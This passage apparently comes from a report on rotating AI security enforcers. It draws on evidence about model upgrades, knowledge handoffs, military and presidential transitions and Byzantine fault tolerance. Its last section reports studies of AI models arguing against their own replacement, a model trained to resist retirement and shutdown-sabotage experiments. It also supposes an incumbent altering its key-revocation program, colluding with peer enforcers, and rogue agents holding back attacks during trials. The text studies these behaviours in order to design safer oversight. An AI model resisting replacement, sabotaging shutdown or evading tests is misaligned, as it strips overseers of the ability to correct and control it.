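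Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower a year after the mayor's party changed. In a 2018 working version, Akhtari and colleagues estimated that this drop was about a third the size of the gain from successful reforms such as smaller classes. The share of schools with a new headmaster rose by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers new to their school by 11. Local schools that the mayor did not control showed no significant change in staffing or scores, so a general shock to the area is an unlikely explanation. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

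The new headmasters had 1.8 fewer years of experience in the role, and fewer of the teachers had degrees. Akhtari and colleagues calculated that these differences did not fully explain the drop in scores. School staff also reported less training and less collaboration, so the disruption itself probably did harm. An operator can test replacements to avoid weaker ones, but even an excellent successor may disrupt arrangements that worked.

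It is less certain that replacing staff caused the whole drop. Headmaster replacement rose by 39 points in poorer municipalities and 13 in richer ones, yet the researchers could not show that scores fell further in the poorer ones. They suggest scores there were already too low to fall much. The damage may also be temporary, since the effects three and five years after the election were still negative but not statistically significant.

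Police leaders in Rajasthan, India, tried the opposite policy of keeping staff in place, hoping that officers who expected to stay would get to know the area and build trust. In *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 162 police stations to different reforms, and 125 of them were supposed to freeze transfers. The freeze was only partial, with 21 per cent of staff leaving these stations during the project, compared with 32 per cent in the control group.

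Surveyors then posed as victims of crimes such as phone theft and tried to report them. Officers at stations with the freeze but without the other management reforms were no more likely to register the case or to be very polite. This is a weak test of expertise, because registering a stolen phone depends more on willingness than on local knowledge. A three-day course on dealing with the public did better, making officers politer and victims more satisfied, so keeping experienced staff may achieve little where the problem isn't a lack of experience.

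### What breaks when a new model takes over

Companies that build on AI models already have to replace them. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions 12 to 18 months after general release. An operator that rents a model for the work described in section 4 therefore has a term limit set by the provider.

A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at the same task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human judges with AI judges that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the same instructions, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56 to 36 per cent on one set of queries and from 60 to 39 per cent on another.

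Yu and colleagues report that this upgrade lost 28.0 per cent of the older model's correct judgements. Their accuracy figures fit only if that is a share of all judgements, because agreement fell by at least 20 points, and losing 28 per cent of the correct judgements would have lowered it by at most 17. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements its predecessor had got right. The smallest loss was 2.3 per cent, in the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

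Better average results can hide such losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but by the same measure it got wrong 5.7 per cent of the judgements that the older version had got right. If the enforcer on section 4 improved in this way, the operator's overall score would rise, but the new enforcer would miss a rogue agent that the incumbent used to catch.

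Detailed rules do not reliably prevent losses when a model is upgraded. A prompt that broke each judgement into a list of questions reduced the loss in the GPT upgrade from 28.0 to 11.5 per cent, but raised it in a smaller Gemini upgrade from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent. With this prompt, a third of the losses among the Gemini Flash models came from newer versions judging slightly relevant passages completely irrelevant. An enforcer with a similar tendency might treat a slightly suspicious process as harmless.

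Search relevance is very different from security, but tests on other tasks also show failures after an upgrade. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that prompts at a company called Tursio passed every test on an older GPT-4 model, but only 98 and 97.3 per cent of tests on two newer versions. If 2 per cent of decisions on section 4 went wrong in this way, there would be 200 wrong decisions a month.

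*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude models. Given a request with missing data, an older model filled in the file, while several newer ones returned it empty because of security concerns. One model also failed a test it had passed the day before, possibly because the provider had made an unannounced change.

If the operator knew in advance which decisions a new enforcer would get wrong, staff could check only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign across five updates within model families and six benchmarks, and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to answers worked better on harder mathematics and code. The operator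 would therefore have to find out which sign suits enforcement. It is safer to replay old cases and check every changed decision, including those where the successor is probably right.

Unfinished work also causes problems. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again pays twice, and one that assumes the job is done never sends the receipt. In section 4, the incumbent might have frozen a rogue agent but not yet cancelled its credentials. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses its title to name the extra work a successor must do because its predecessor left too little information.

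A replacement enforcer has to continue its predecessor's work as well as find the right records. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested six models on 1,039 tasks that another agent had begun. It gave each model separate scores for recovering the earlier work and for continuing it, and concluded that skill at locating evidence is not enough to choose a successor by.

### What to pass on

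Copying the incumbent's whole memory would avoid much of this relearning but might also copy the incumbent's drift, while wiping the memory would lose the useful knowledge along with the bad habits.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much knowledge is lost when agents pass on notes. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, in which, for example, two lamps show how to set two dials. One agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In a parallel chain, eight agents each played once and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. One model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of attempts with a note by the game's designer and in 0.6 per cent without one, so 300 characters were enough to hold the rules.

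The chains still learned less. After eight agents, a chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four games, and the notes lost 19 to 48 per cent of what a model gained from its full history. A new agent that received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writers could also read the record of every earlier game, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest.

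Liu asked the writers to record their evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and rejected ideas, but these instructions did little to reduce the loss. A rule that takes several games to notice never gets into a note if each writer has seen only one game. Similarly, a rogue agent that probes section 4 once every ten months might never appear in the notes of enforcers with eight-month terms, although the pattern would be plain in the logs.

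This supports **passing on raw evidence without the incumbent's conclusions**. The successor would receive records of what each agent did and how each incident ended, then write its own notes. Because there are 80,000 decisions to read, something other than the incumbent should select the important ones. Raw evidence can also carry drift, as the transcripts in Menon and colleagues' trading simulations did. The operator should therefore leave out the incumbent's verdicts where it can, and take the records from systems that the incumbent could not edit. Nobody in Liu's games was trying to mislead a successor, so the experiment did not test how well this would work against a compromised incumbent.

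**Having people check the notes** keeps conclusions that took months to reach. It works best for short notes with clear claims, such as "this program copies itself every night at midnight", which staff can compare with the logs. Reviewers are less likely to notice an omission, or a requirement that has become a suggestion. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind of failure. In each case, one agent had correctly found a problem that had to block further action, and the test varied the handoff that the next agent received. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the problem, the block stopped working in 76.7 per cent of cases. After several rounds of summarising, it stopped working in 97.2 per cent. The text often still mentioned the problem, so a reviewer checking for false statements might have approved the handoff.

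**Retraining from the original data** means training the successor on the examples the operator approved before the incumbent entered service, plus recent incidents that people have labelled. The training data include nothing the incumbent wrote. Of the options, this one best keeps the incumbent's influence out of the successor's weights, but it also preserves the least local knowledge, because the original data contain none of the adversaries that appeared later. Its value depends on how many recent incidents staff have time to label.

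**Keeping the retired enforcer as an adviser without powers** preserves knowledge that nobody thought to write down. The operator could run it on a machine with no network access, where it could answer questions but not freeze anything. But experience in state legislatures suggests that permanent expert advisers can gain power over newcomers. An adviser that had drifted could argue for its old exceptions in every case, and it might exaggerate how much the section needs it to avoid being retired completely. The successor should record its own decision before it sees the advice, and the adviser should have an end date too.

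The operator can combine these methods. A sensible default would be to pass on independent logs, let the successor draft new notes from them, and have people check any note that would make enforcement more lenient. Staff could consult the adviser for the first month or two, when its advice is most useful. Retraining matters mainly if the incumbent's weights changed while it was in service.

### An inherited allow-list

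Suppose section 4 has an allow-list of programs that may copy themselves without being frozen. The operator approved 20 entries at the start. Over eight months, the incumbent added 60 more, mostly after complaints. Of these, 48 are harmless and 12 are mistakes, but nobody knows yet which are which. One of the mistakes is an entry for a rogue agent that posed as a backup tool.

If the successor inherits the full list, customers notice no change, but all 12 mistakes remain. The successor may also treat the 60 additions as a guide to what counts as acceptable and add similar ones. If the operator goes back to the original 20 entries, the mistakes disappear, but the successor freezes 48 harmless programs. Staff then get many complaints and may put entries back without checking them, which could recreate the incumbent's list within a week.

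The operator could instead suspend the 60 additions and have the successor judge each one from the logs before it takes over. If it judged three-quarters of each group correctly, it would reject 9 of the 12 mistakes and keep 36 of the 48 harmless programs. Staff could then check the 39 entries it kept, at perhaps 15 minutes each.

| Method | Mistaken entries that remain | Harmless programs frozen |
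|---|---|---|
| Copy the incumbent's list | 12 | 0 |
| Restore the original 20 entries | 0 | 48 |
| Successor judges each addition | 3 | 12 |
| Staff also check what it kept, and catch two of the three mistakes | 1 | 12 |

Checking the approvals before the rejections makes sense because the owners of 12 frozen programs will soon complain, whereas the owner of a rogue agent that gets through will stay quiet. The checks would take staff about 10 hours per changeover. With 8-month terms, the fleet has 18 changeovers a year, so the total would be about 175 hours a year if every section were like this one.

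The successor should see what each program did but not what its owner said about it, because an argument that persuaded the incumbent may work again. Repeated summarizing can also remove the conditions on a permission. For example, permission to copy files to one server between midnight and 1 a.m. can become "backup tool: allowed". The operator should store such conditions as settings that the software enforces, so that no summary can weaken them.

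Retraining would not fix the list, because the list is stored outside the model's weights. The retired incumbent could explain why it added an entry and point staff to the relevant logs, but its opinion that the entry is safe should count for little, since the review is testing that opinion.

### Keeping people able to judge a successor

All of these checks need staff who can tell a good decision from a bad one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI erodes this skill. It starts from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare case the machine can't handle. If the argument in section 4 is right, staff who have approved the enforcer's decisions for three years may no longer be able to investigate a suspicious process themselves, and newer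 staff may never have learned how.

Experts can also trust AI too much. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Staff who compare two enforcers could make a similar mistake by choosing the one with the more fluent explanations. If the operator then trains successors on decisions that staff have approved, careless approvals will teach the next enforcer to produce decisions that tired staff accept.

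This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from tasks such as writing and programming. It considers the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues in reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how quickly a security team would lose its skill.

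The most direct remedy in the paper is regular practice without AI. Staff could investigate a sample of section 4's cases by hand each month and record their verdicts before seeing the enforcer's. This would also produce independently labelled cases for testing or training a successor.

The paper also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The operator might hide 20 wrong decisions among the 400 that staff review in a quarter. If staff catch 18 in one quarter and 11 in a later one, they need retraining before they choose another successor. The Rajasthan trial offers some evidence that such tests can change behaviour. Control stations registered 48 per cent of cases the first time someone posing as a crime victim visited. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the rate was close to 75 per cent after five earlier visits, even though the researchers had promised not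 to pass the results to the officers' superiors. The visits probably made officers try harder, but a reviewer who no longer understands the logs will need practice as well as tests.

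## Handing over without a gap in protection

Section 4 needs protection throughout the handover, even if the successor is well prepared. If the operator switches off the current enforcer too early, the section is unguarded until the successor is ready. The successor has also never faced a live attack there. For a time, both systems may hold credentials that can freeze processes, which gives an intruder two targets instead of one. It may also be unclear which system is responsible, so that each leaves a suspicious process to the other, or one releases a process the other has just frozen.

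### The transfer from NATO to Afghan forces

*Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) provides detailed evidence about a handover under attack. It studies how ISAF, the NATO-led force in the war in Afghanistan, passed responsibility for security to the Afghan army and police.

ISAF had up to 140,000 troops at about 825 bases. Between March 2011 and June 2013, the Afghan president announced five groups of districts to be handed over. In each district, ISAF moved into a supporting role over 3 to 12 months, and its troops usually closed their bases and left some time after that. The transition formally ended in December 2014.

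The study used military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks from 2008 to 2014 and surveys of about 370,000 Afghans from 2008 to 2016. Because the 377 districts passed to Afghan command at different times, the study could compare trends in transferred districts with trends in those still under ISAF. Politics influenced which districts went first, so the order was not random. But violence had not been falling faster in the chosen districts before their transfer, which supports the comparison.

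After the transfer of responsibility, attacks that caused casualties fell by about 0.12 standard deviations. Direct gunfire and roadside bombs fell slightly less. The share of residents who said security had recently improved rose by 2.7 percentage points, against an average of 32 per cent. Their views on whether the Taliban controlled the area did not change.

The effect of the troops' departure is harder to measure, because commanders may have closed bases first where they expected calm. A simple comparison shows no effect on violence. Fetzer and colleagues therefore replaced the date of departure with distance from the ten airports that could handle large cargo planes. Most heavy equipment had to leave through those airports, so ISAF tended to close the farthest bases first. Unlike the actual date, distance does not depend on where commanders expected calm.

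By this method, violence rose by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations after the troops left, more than cancelling the earlier fall. Residents saw the Afghan army more often but were less likely to say it brought security. The estimate assumes that remote districts had no other reason to become more violent after 2011. The result held when the researchers controlled for distance to ordinary airports and to provincial borders. However, they could date the closure of only 170 of the 338 main bases.

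Several explanations fit the fall in violence but not the surge. If Afghan forces were better at the job, or if the Taliban found it harder to recruit without foreign targets, the calm should have lasted. Afghan command may instead have worked well while ISAF was still helping, but the researchers found no sign of this in air support, medical evacuations, bomb clearance or the conduct of Afghan troops.

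They conclude that the Taliban were probably lying low. In their model, the Taliban in a district are either strong or weak, and ISAF cannot tell which. ISAF watches the violence during the handover and then decides whether to keep its troops there. Suppose ISAF puts the chance that the Taliban are strong at 30 per cent, and that it would lose 0.5 by staying and 1 from the attacks a strong Taliban would carry out after it left. If there are attacks during the handover, ISAF learns that the Taliban are strong and stays, since 0.5 is less than 1. If there are none, it leaves, since 0.5 is more than the expected loss of 0.3 from leaving. A strong Taliban that cares more about the later period therefore holds its fire. This can happen whenever 1 − σ < cμ < 1, where σ is the chance that the Taliban are weak and cμ is the loss from staying.

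Violence fell in each district as its transfer began. In slides from 2020, Fetzer and colleagues point out that waiting for the 2014 deadline would not explain this pattern, because the Taliban could have waited everywhere at once. The US Defense Department took the calm as a good sign and reported in July 2013 that Afghan forces were increasingly effective. Fetzer and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the Taliban held back just to let the troops pack up faster. They describe a similar lull and surge around the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989 and the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011, but without a comparable statistical test.

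A rogue agent on section 4 could also stop attacking for a while if it can tell that a successor is on trial. Suppose the operator thinks a successor is as likely to be ready as not, and that a ready one has a 90 per cent chance of a month without incidents. If rogue agents attack as usual, an unready successor might have only a 20 per cent chance of such a month, so a month without incidents would raise the operator's confidence that the successor is ready from 50 to 82 per cent. If they hold back, an unready successor might have an 80 per cent chance, and the same result would raise that confidence only to 53 per cent.

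The operator should therefore stage its own attacks during the trial. If the successor stops all 60 attacks in a varied set, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of attacks like those. The result gives little evidence of how well the successor would handle attacks the staff have not thought of.

The comparison with Afghanistan is limited because the Afghan forces lost a much stronger partner, while a new enforcer may be at least as capable as the one it replaces. But the timing of the surge suggests that the operator should check section 4 most closely after the incumbent and any extra staff have left, when it would be natural to relax.

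### The shortened presidential transition of 2000–01

A handover can also go wrong because decisions stall. A 36-day legal dispute over the result of the American election of November 2000 cut the normal transition period in half. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the new administration did not have its team in place until at least six months after it took office. Tippett reports in *What the 9/11 Commission Found* that only 57 per cent of key national security posts were filled on the day of the attacks, 11 September 2001.

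New presidents are often slow to fill security posts, even without a disputed election. According to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential Transitions are a Perilous Moment for National Security* (2023), none of the last four presidents had filled, or named candidates for, more than 55 per cent of the top security posts by their 30th day in office.

The 2001 change of administration caused problems in filled posts as well as empty ones. *Change and Continuity*, a part of the Commission's report, describes how the new national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, kept the counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, and his entire staff. The heads of the CIA and FBI stayed too. But Clarke could no longer go directly to the committee of cabinet-level officials and had to go through their deputies. On 25 January he asked for the committee to meet about al Qaeda, and it first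 did so on 4 September.

Neither administration responded with force to the attack on the American warship USS Cole, which happened less than four weeks before the election. When the outgoing government left office, the CIA had reached only a preliminary judgement that al Qaeda was responsible. Some senior officials in the new Pentagon team thought too much time had passed to retaliate. According to Rice, nobody ever formally decided against it.

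This suggests that keeping the experts is of limited use when it is unclear who will act on their advice, though it doesn't show that a full-length transition would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission recommended that security checks on possible appointees start immediately after the election, that the Senate vote on nominees within 30 days, and that the outgoing administration give its successor a list of specific threats, current operations and pending decisions. The operator could require a similar list for section 4, including every frozen process and unfinished investigation.

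The Commission also advised that members of the congressional intelligence committees serve without set terms so that they could build up expertise. It therefore saw a drawback in limiting how long overseers serve, even though it was reviewing a serious failure of the existing system.

### Renewing machines without stopping the service

Some computer services continually renew their machines without shutting down. Several machines, called replicas, each run a copy of the service, and a result counts only when enough of them agree. The designers plan for Byzantine faults, in which a machine may do anything, including sending different false messages to different replicas.

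*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, by Castro and Liskov, describes the first such system to renew faulty machines on a schedule. Each machine periodically reboots, replaces its keys and checks its data against the copies on other machines. It does this even if no one suspects a fault, because a machine under an attacker's control may appear to work normally. A hardware timer starts the process, so the machine's software cannot delay it.

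Earlier services of this type were safe only if fewer than a third of the machines became faulty over the service's whole life. With renewal, that limit applies only within a "window of vulnerability", so the service stays safe even if an attacker takes over every machine in the long run, as long as fewer than a third are faulty within any one window. The window is the longest time a machine can stay faulty before it recovers, plus twice the interval between key changes. In one test, machines that renewed themselves every 3.5 minutes and changed keys every 15 seconds had a window of 4 minutes. Windows of 1.5 to about 10 minutes slowed the service by 2 to 27 per cent.

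The number of machines needed follows from two requirements. Let n be the number of machines, f the number that may be faulty at once, and q the number that must agree before a decision counts. Faulty machines may refuse to vote, so the others must be enough to decide without them, which means that q can be at most n − f. Faulty machines may also vote for two conflicting decisions. To prevent both from passing, any two groups of q machines must have at least one sound machine in common. Two such groups share at least 2q − n machines, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. Substituting n − f for q gives:

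n ≥ 3f + 1

To tolerate one faulty machine, the service needs four machines, and three of them must agree. If one of the four is faulty and another is rebooting, only two non-faulty machines can vote, so the service stops.

When k machines may be under renewal at once, q can be at most n − f − k, and the same steps give:

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, gives this requirement for a general service that cannot rely on messages arriving on time. With f = 1 and k = 1, the service needs six machines instead of four, and four of the six must agree. Some services need fewer machines. A firewall that Sousa and colleagues designed for power grids and similar infrastructure needs only 2f + k + 1, or four for the same values of f and k.

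The 12 enforcers normally guard separate sections, so they do not back one another up in this way. But the operator could have the whole fleet vote on drastic actions, such as disconnecting a machine. If the operator replaces one enforcer at a time, 12 is exactly enough to tolerate three faulty ones, and an action would need eight votes. If it replaces three at a time, the fleet could tolerate only one faulty enforcer.

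Sound AI enforcers with different designs may disagree about a borderline case, unlike replicas, which run deterministic programs and should all give the same answer. If neither side gets eight votes, the machine stays connected unless the operator has set a different default or a person decides otherwise.

Both formulas assume a number of faults, and the usual reason for assuming a low number is that machines fail independently. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) notes that a shared vulnerability can make many fail together. Castro and Liskov warn that if failures are strongly correlated, the service may be no safer than a single machine. They recommend giving the machines different operating systems, software, administrators and locations. If one message can fool all 12 enforcers, requiring eight votes adds almost no protection.

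A renewed machine also needs records from before its renewal. *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?* (2026) examines a machine that keeps its identity and signing key but loses its memory of earlier votes. Suppose A, B, C and D need three votes to decide, and D is faulty. A, C and D vote to keep a process frozen. C then restarts, loses its record of that vote, and joins B and D in voting to release the process. Both decisions now have three valid votes, although only D is faulty. The paper's remedy is for each machine to save its vote in a lasting record before sending its signature. Similarly, an operator that wipes a new enforcer's memory should still give it a list of the decisions that remain in force.

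If at most k machines can renew at once, renewing all n takes at least n/k rounds, rounded up. If the 12 enforcers hand over one at a time and each handover takes a month, a full cycle takes a year. The 8-month terms in the earlier example would therefore sometimes require two handovers at once.

The schedule should also leave room for emergencies. In the design by Sousa and colleagues, a machine is renewed early if at least f + 1 others report it as faulty, because at least one of those reports must come from a sound machine. The renewal starts immediately if the fault is certain, but waits for a reserved slot if it is only suspected, so that false alarms cannot take too many sound machines out of service. With f = 1 and k = 1, the reserved slots double the length of the cycle. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) treats when to renew each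 machine as an optimisation problem. With 12 machines, there are 4,096 possible combinations of machines to renew at each step, so its method decides about one machine at a time.

### Staggering the 12 changes

Suppose a section has 12 enforcers, each serving a 12-month term, and the operator replaces one a month. Before taking over, each successor shadows the section for a month. It watches and records what it would do, but has no power to act. The operator therefore always has 13 systems running, 8 per cent more than without shadowing. At any time, systems with less than three months' service hold three of the 12 posts.

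| | One change a month | All 12 change together |
|---|---|---|
| Most systems running at once | 13 | 24 |
| Extra months of running time per year | 12 | 12 |
| Posts held by systems with under three months' service | 3 at all times | 12 for three months, then none |
| Sections with a flawed new design if the flaw takes two months to show | 2, if the operator then stops | 12 |

Staggering replacements keeps the network from ever depending entirely on new enforcers. Experienced enforcers on other sections can cover for a successor that fails, and staff review one trial at a time instead of 12 at once. Staggering does not reduce the total cost of shadowing or the fleet's average inexperience over a year.

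But with staggering, a rogue agent can find a newcomer on any day of the year. If it can escape through any section, one weak section is enough. Changing all 12 together would limit the danger to three months, when the operator could bring in extra staff, but a failure in those months could affect the whole network. Staggering is probably the better choice for this fleet, provided the operator gives the three newest enforcers extra protection, such as a second system that reviews their decisions to release frozen processes.

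The operator should also vary the order of the sections, because a fixed order would make the next handover predictable.

### The steps of a handover

The handover on section 4 starts with tests on an isolated copy of the section. The successor replays old cases and faces staged attacks under the same instructions it will have in service. It holds no live credentials yet, so a failure at this stage only delays the handover.

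Once a successor passes its tests, it shadows the incumbent for a month. The successor should receive logs directly from the network, not from the incumbent. If the two disagree on 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions, staff have 200 cases to examine, which takes about 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The staged attacks continue during this month, and some should look like the start of a real incident so that the successor cannot easily recognise them as tests.

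Staff then confirm that the successor has accepted each open case. Authority passes at a single recorded moment, after which only the successor's orders are valid. The network can enforce this by attaching the current term number to every order and rejecting any order with an old number. Castro and Liskov use a similar safeguard, in which machines reject messages that carry outdated keys, so an attacker cannot impersonate a machine after its renewal.

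The operator issues the successor's credentials shortly before the transfer, checks that they work, and revokes the incumbent's as soon as authority has passed. Revoking the incumbent's credentials too early could leave no system able to act, while revoking them late would leave two systems with the same powers. If staff took two weeks to revoke them each time and there were 12 replacements a year, a retired enforcer would still have working credentials on 168 days of the year.

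Finally, the operator keeps the retired enforcer in case the successor fails. The operator stores it switched off and without credentials, so that restarting it takes a deliberate decision by staff. If staff restart it, they issue new credentials that expire on a set date.

### How long a way back can stay open

The option to return to the previous system needs to stay open long enough for ordinary problems to appear. After only two weeks on section 4, a successor may not yet have encountered the harmless month-end tests that look like an attack. A month includes at least one round of these tests.

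A longer recall period starts to weaken the term limit. If the operator can recall each enforcer for one month after its replacement, one retired enforcer is available at any time, and if the period is three months, three are available. If it is a year, there is a complete second fleet in storage, and every retired enforcer might return to its old post. An incumbent that wanted to return would also have a reason to leave its successor a badly prepared section.

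For a 12-month term, one month is a reasonable limit on how long after the term ends the incumbent can be brought back, and more than three would be hard to justify. These figures are judgements, since nobody has tested them on AI enforcers. A return should last only until another candidate is ready, and it should not start a new term. If the incumbent could return as late as month 13 and stay for at most a month, it would be permanently retired by month 14.

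Going back to the incumbent may also be dangerous. At the illustrative rate of one takeover per 24 months of sound service, an enforcer has a 39 per cent chance of being compromised by the end of a 12-month term. A safer fallback is an archived copy of the incumbent from when the operator first approved it. This copy would have less information about the section, but it would not be affected by a takeover during the term.

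A rogue agent that knows when the operator will lose the option to reinstate the old incumbent could wait for that date, as the Taliban seem to have waited for the troops to leave. Extending the option would only move the date. The operator should instead continue the staged attacks after the option expires and always keep another tested candidate ready. If the successor on section 4 fails in its fifth month, that candidate can take over, and the old incumbent stays retired.

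## Retiring an incumbent that resists

So far, the incumbent on section 4 has not resisted retirement at the end of its term, but it might. If the operator asks for its opinion of the successor, it might give a long list of reasons to wait. It might interfere with the retirement, for example by altering the program that cancels its keys. One of the other 11 enforcers might also help it by marking down the successor's test results or keeping a secret copy of the incumbent.

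An enforcer may resist retirement even if it has no wish to live, because it cannot guard section 4 after somebody switches it off. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few means, including their own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in the theory, which is that an AI may have many goals, and survival can help with one of them while working against others. An enforcer that also cares about respecting the operator's decisions has a reason to leave when told to. An operator therefore can't predict from the theory alone what a given model will do.

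### Biased advice against replacement

The operator has good reason to ask the incumbent about its successor, because nobody else knows the section as well. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested how far a model's advice depends on whether it is the one that would be replaced. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores higher on standard tests, by 2 percentage points on average and never more than 5. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the incumbent and once as the candidate, with the same test scores both times.

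A model is consistent if it takes the same position on an upgrade whether it is cast as the incumbent or as the candidate to replace it. The Self-Preservation Rate is the share of scenarios in which a model opposes the upgrade as incumbent but supports it as candidate, changing its judgement in its own favour. The rate compares each model only with itself, so it does not depend on how large an improvement should be before a company upgrades.

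Among 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first. Thirteen models exceeded 40 per cent. Neither more capable nor newer models were reliably better. The rate was 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 61.3 per cent for its successor, GPT-5.2. When the biased models were incumbents, they often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were candidates.

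Some reluctance to upgrade is sensible because changing systems has downsides. To allow for this, Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios without playing either role. When the candidate was only slightly better, these neutral judges often kept the old system too. As the gap grew, they switched to the candidate, while strongly biased models playing the incumbent still favored keeping it. When models played the candidate, their decisions consistently matched the neutral judgments. When the models with the highest rates played the incumbent, their decisions matched only weakly or tended to go the other way. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from incumbents defending their place rather than from candidates overselling themselves.

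In another version of the test, which is closer to enforcement, the incumbent was as capable as the candidate but known to be more likely to produce malicious code or rely on vulnerable components. Rates for six models ranged from 30.8 to 78.4 per cent. Compared with the original test, rates fell for three models and rose for three, including a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which went from 33 to 46 per cent. An enforcer might therefore argue for staying on even when the operator has evidence that it is unsafe.

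Suppose the operator thinks the successor is equally likely to be better or worse than the incumbent. If the incumbent objects every time the successor is worse and 90 per cent of the time when it is better, an objection should raise the operator's confidence that the successor is worse from 50 to only about 53 per cent. The specific facts the incumbent cites may still be worth checking.

An incumbent's agreement to be replaced may not be good evidence that its successor is better. In a further test with real models and their published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores than its own, in 51 to 100 per cent of trials. Migliarini and colleagues caution that a low rate of resistance may reflect deference instead of sound judgement. A deferential enforcer would be easy to retire, but a rogue agent might also persuade it to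 accept a worse successor.

Letting models reason for longer reduced the bias. The rate for one open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. Some of this improvement may come from models recognising the test, because telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate by 13.5 points. The scenarios were also artificial, and a model told that it is the incumbent may just be playing a part. That would affect how the bias is explained, but an operator who acts on slanted advice is misled either way.

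Some of an incumbent's arguments for staying may be true, which makes them harder to dismiss. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test it was a university help-desk assistant during a change of account systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available, citing the troubleshooting experience it had built up and the risks of the transition. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But an enforcer could make the same argument truthfully, since replacing it does lose experience (section 4).

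### The successor an incumbent accepts most readily

Migliarini and colleagues added different sentences to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B to see what would change the models' attitudes to their replacement.

| What the added sentence told the model | Self-Preservation Rate, standard version | Self-Preservation Rate, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too, for comparison | 81.4% | 38.9% |
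| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Calling the successor a fine-tuned version of the incumbent (the same model with some further training) cut the rate by 8.7 points in the standard version and 16.5 in the reasoning version. The 16.5-point drop is uncertain because the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs.

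The test with real models showed a similar preference for models from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, even though Claude's published results were better than its own. GPT-5.1 also favoured GPT-5.2 over outside challengers, citing compatibility and its developer's safety features. Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether this preference comes from text about product families in the training data or from deliberate training.

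This creates a problem for term limits. The incumbent on section 4 may most readily accept the successor that changes least, and it might resist a separately trained one more. An operator who chooses successors partly for a smooth handover will therefore tend to choose "Model A.1".

The operator could try to calm the incumbent by falsely describing an unrelated successor as a fine-tuned version of it. But an enforcer's work includes reading logs, so it might discover the lie and then have a reason to distrust later statements about its retirement. Migliarini and colleagues also warn that such framing can make a model look aligned without removing the cause of its resistance. It is safer to choose the successor without asking for the incumbent's consent, and to check the successor's lineage carefully if the incumbent is enthusiastic about it.

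### Sabotage of the shutdown

The best-known sabotage experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

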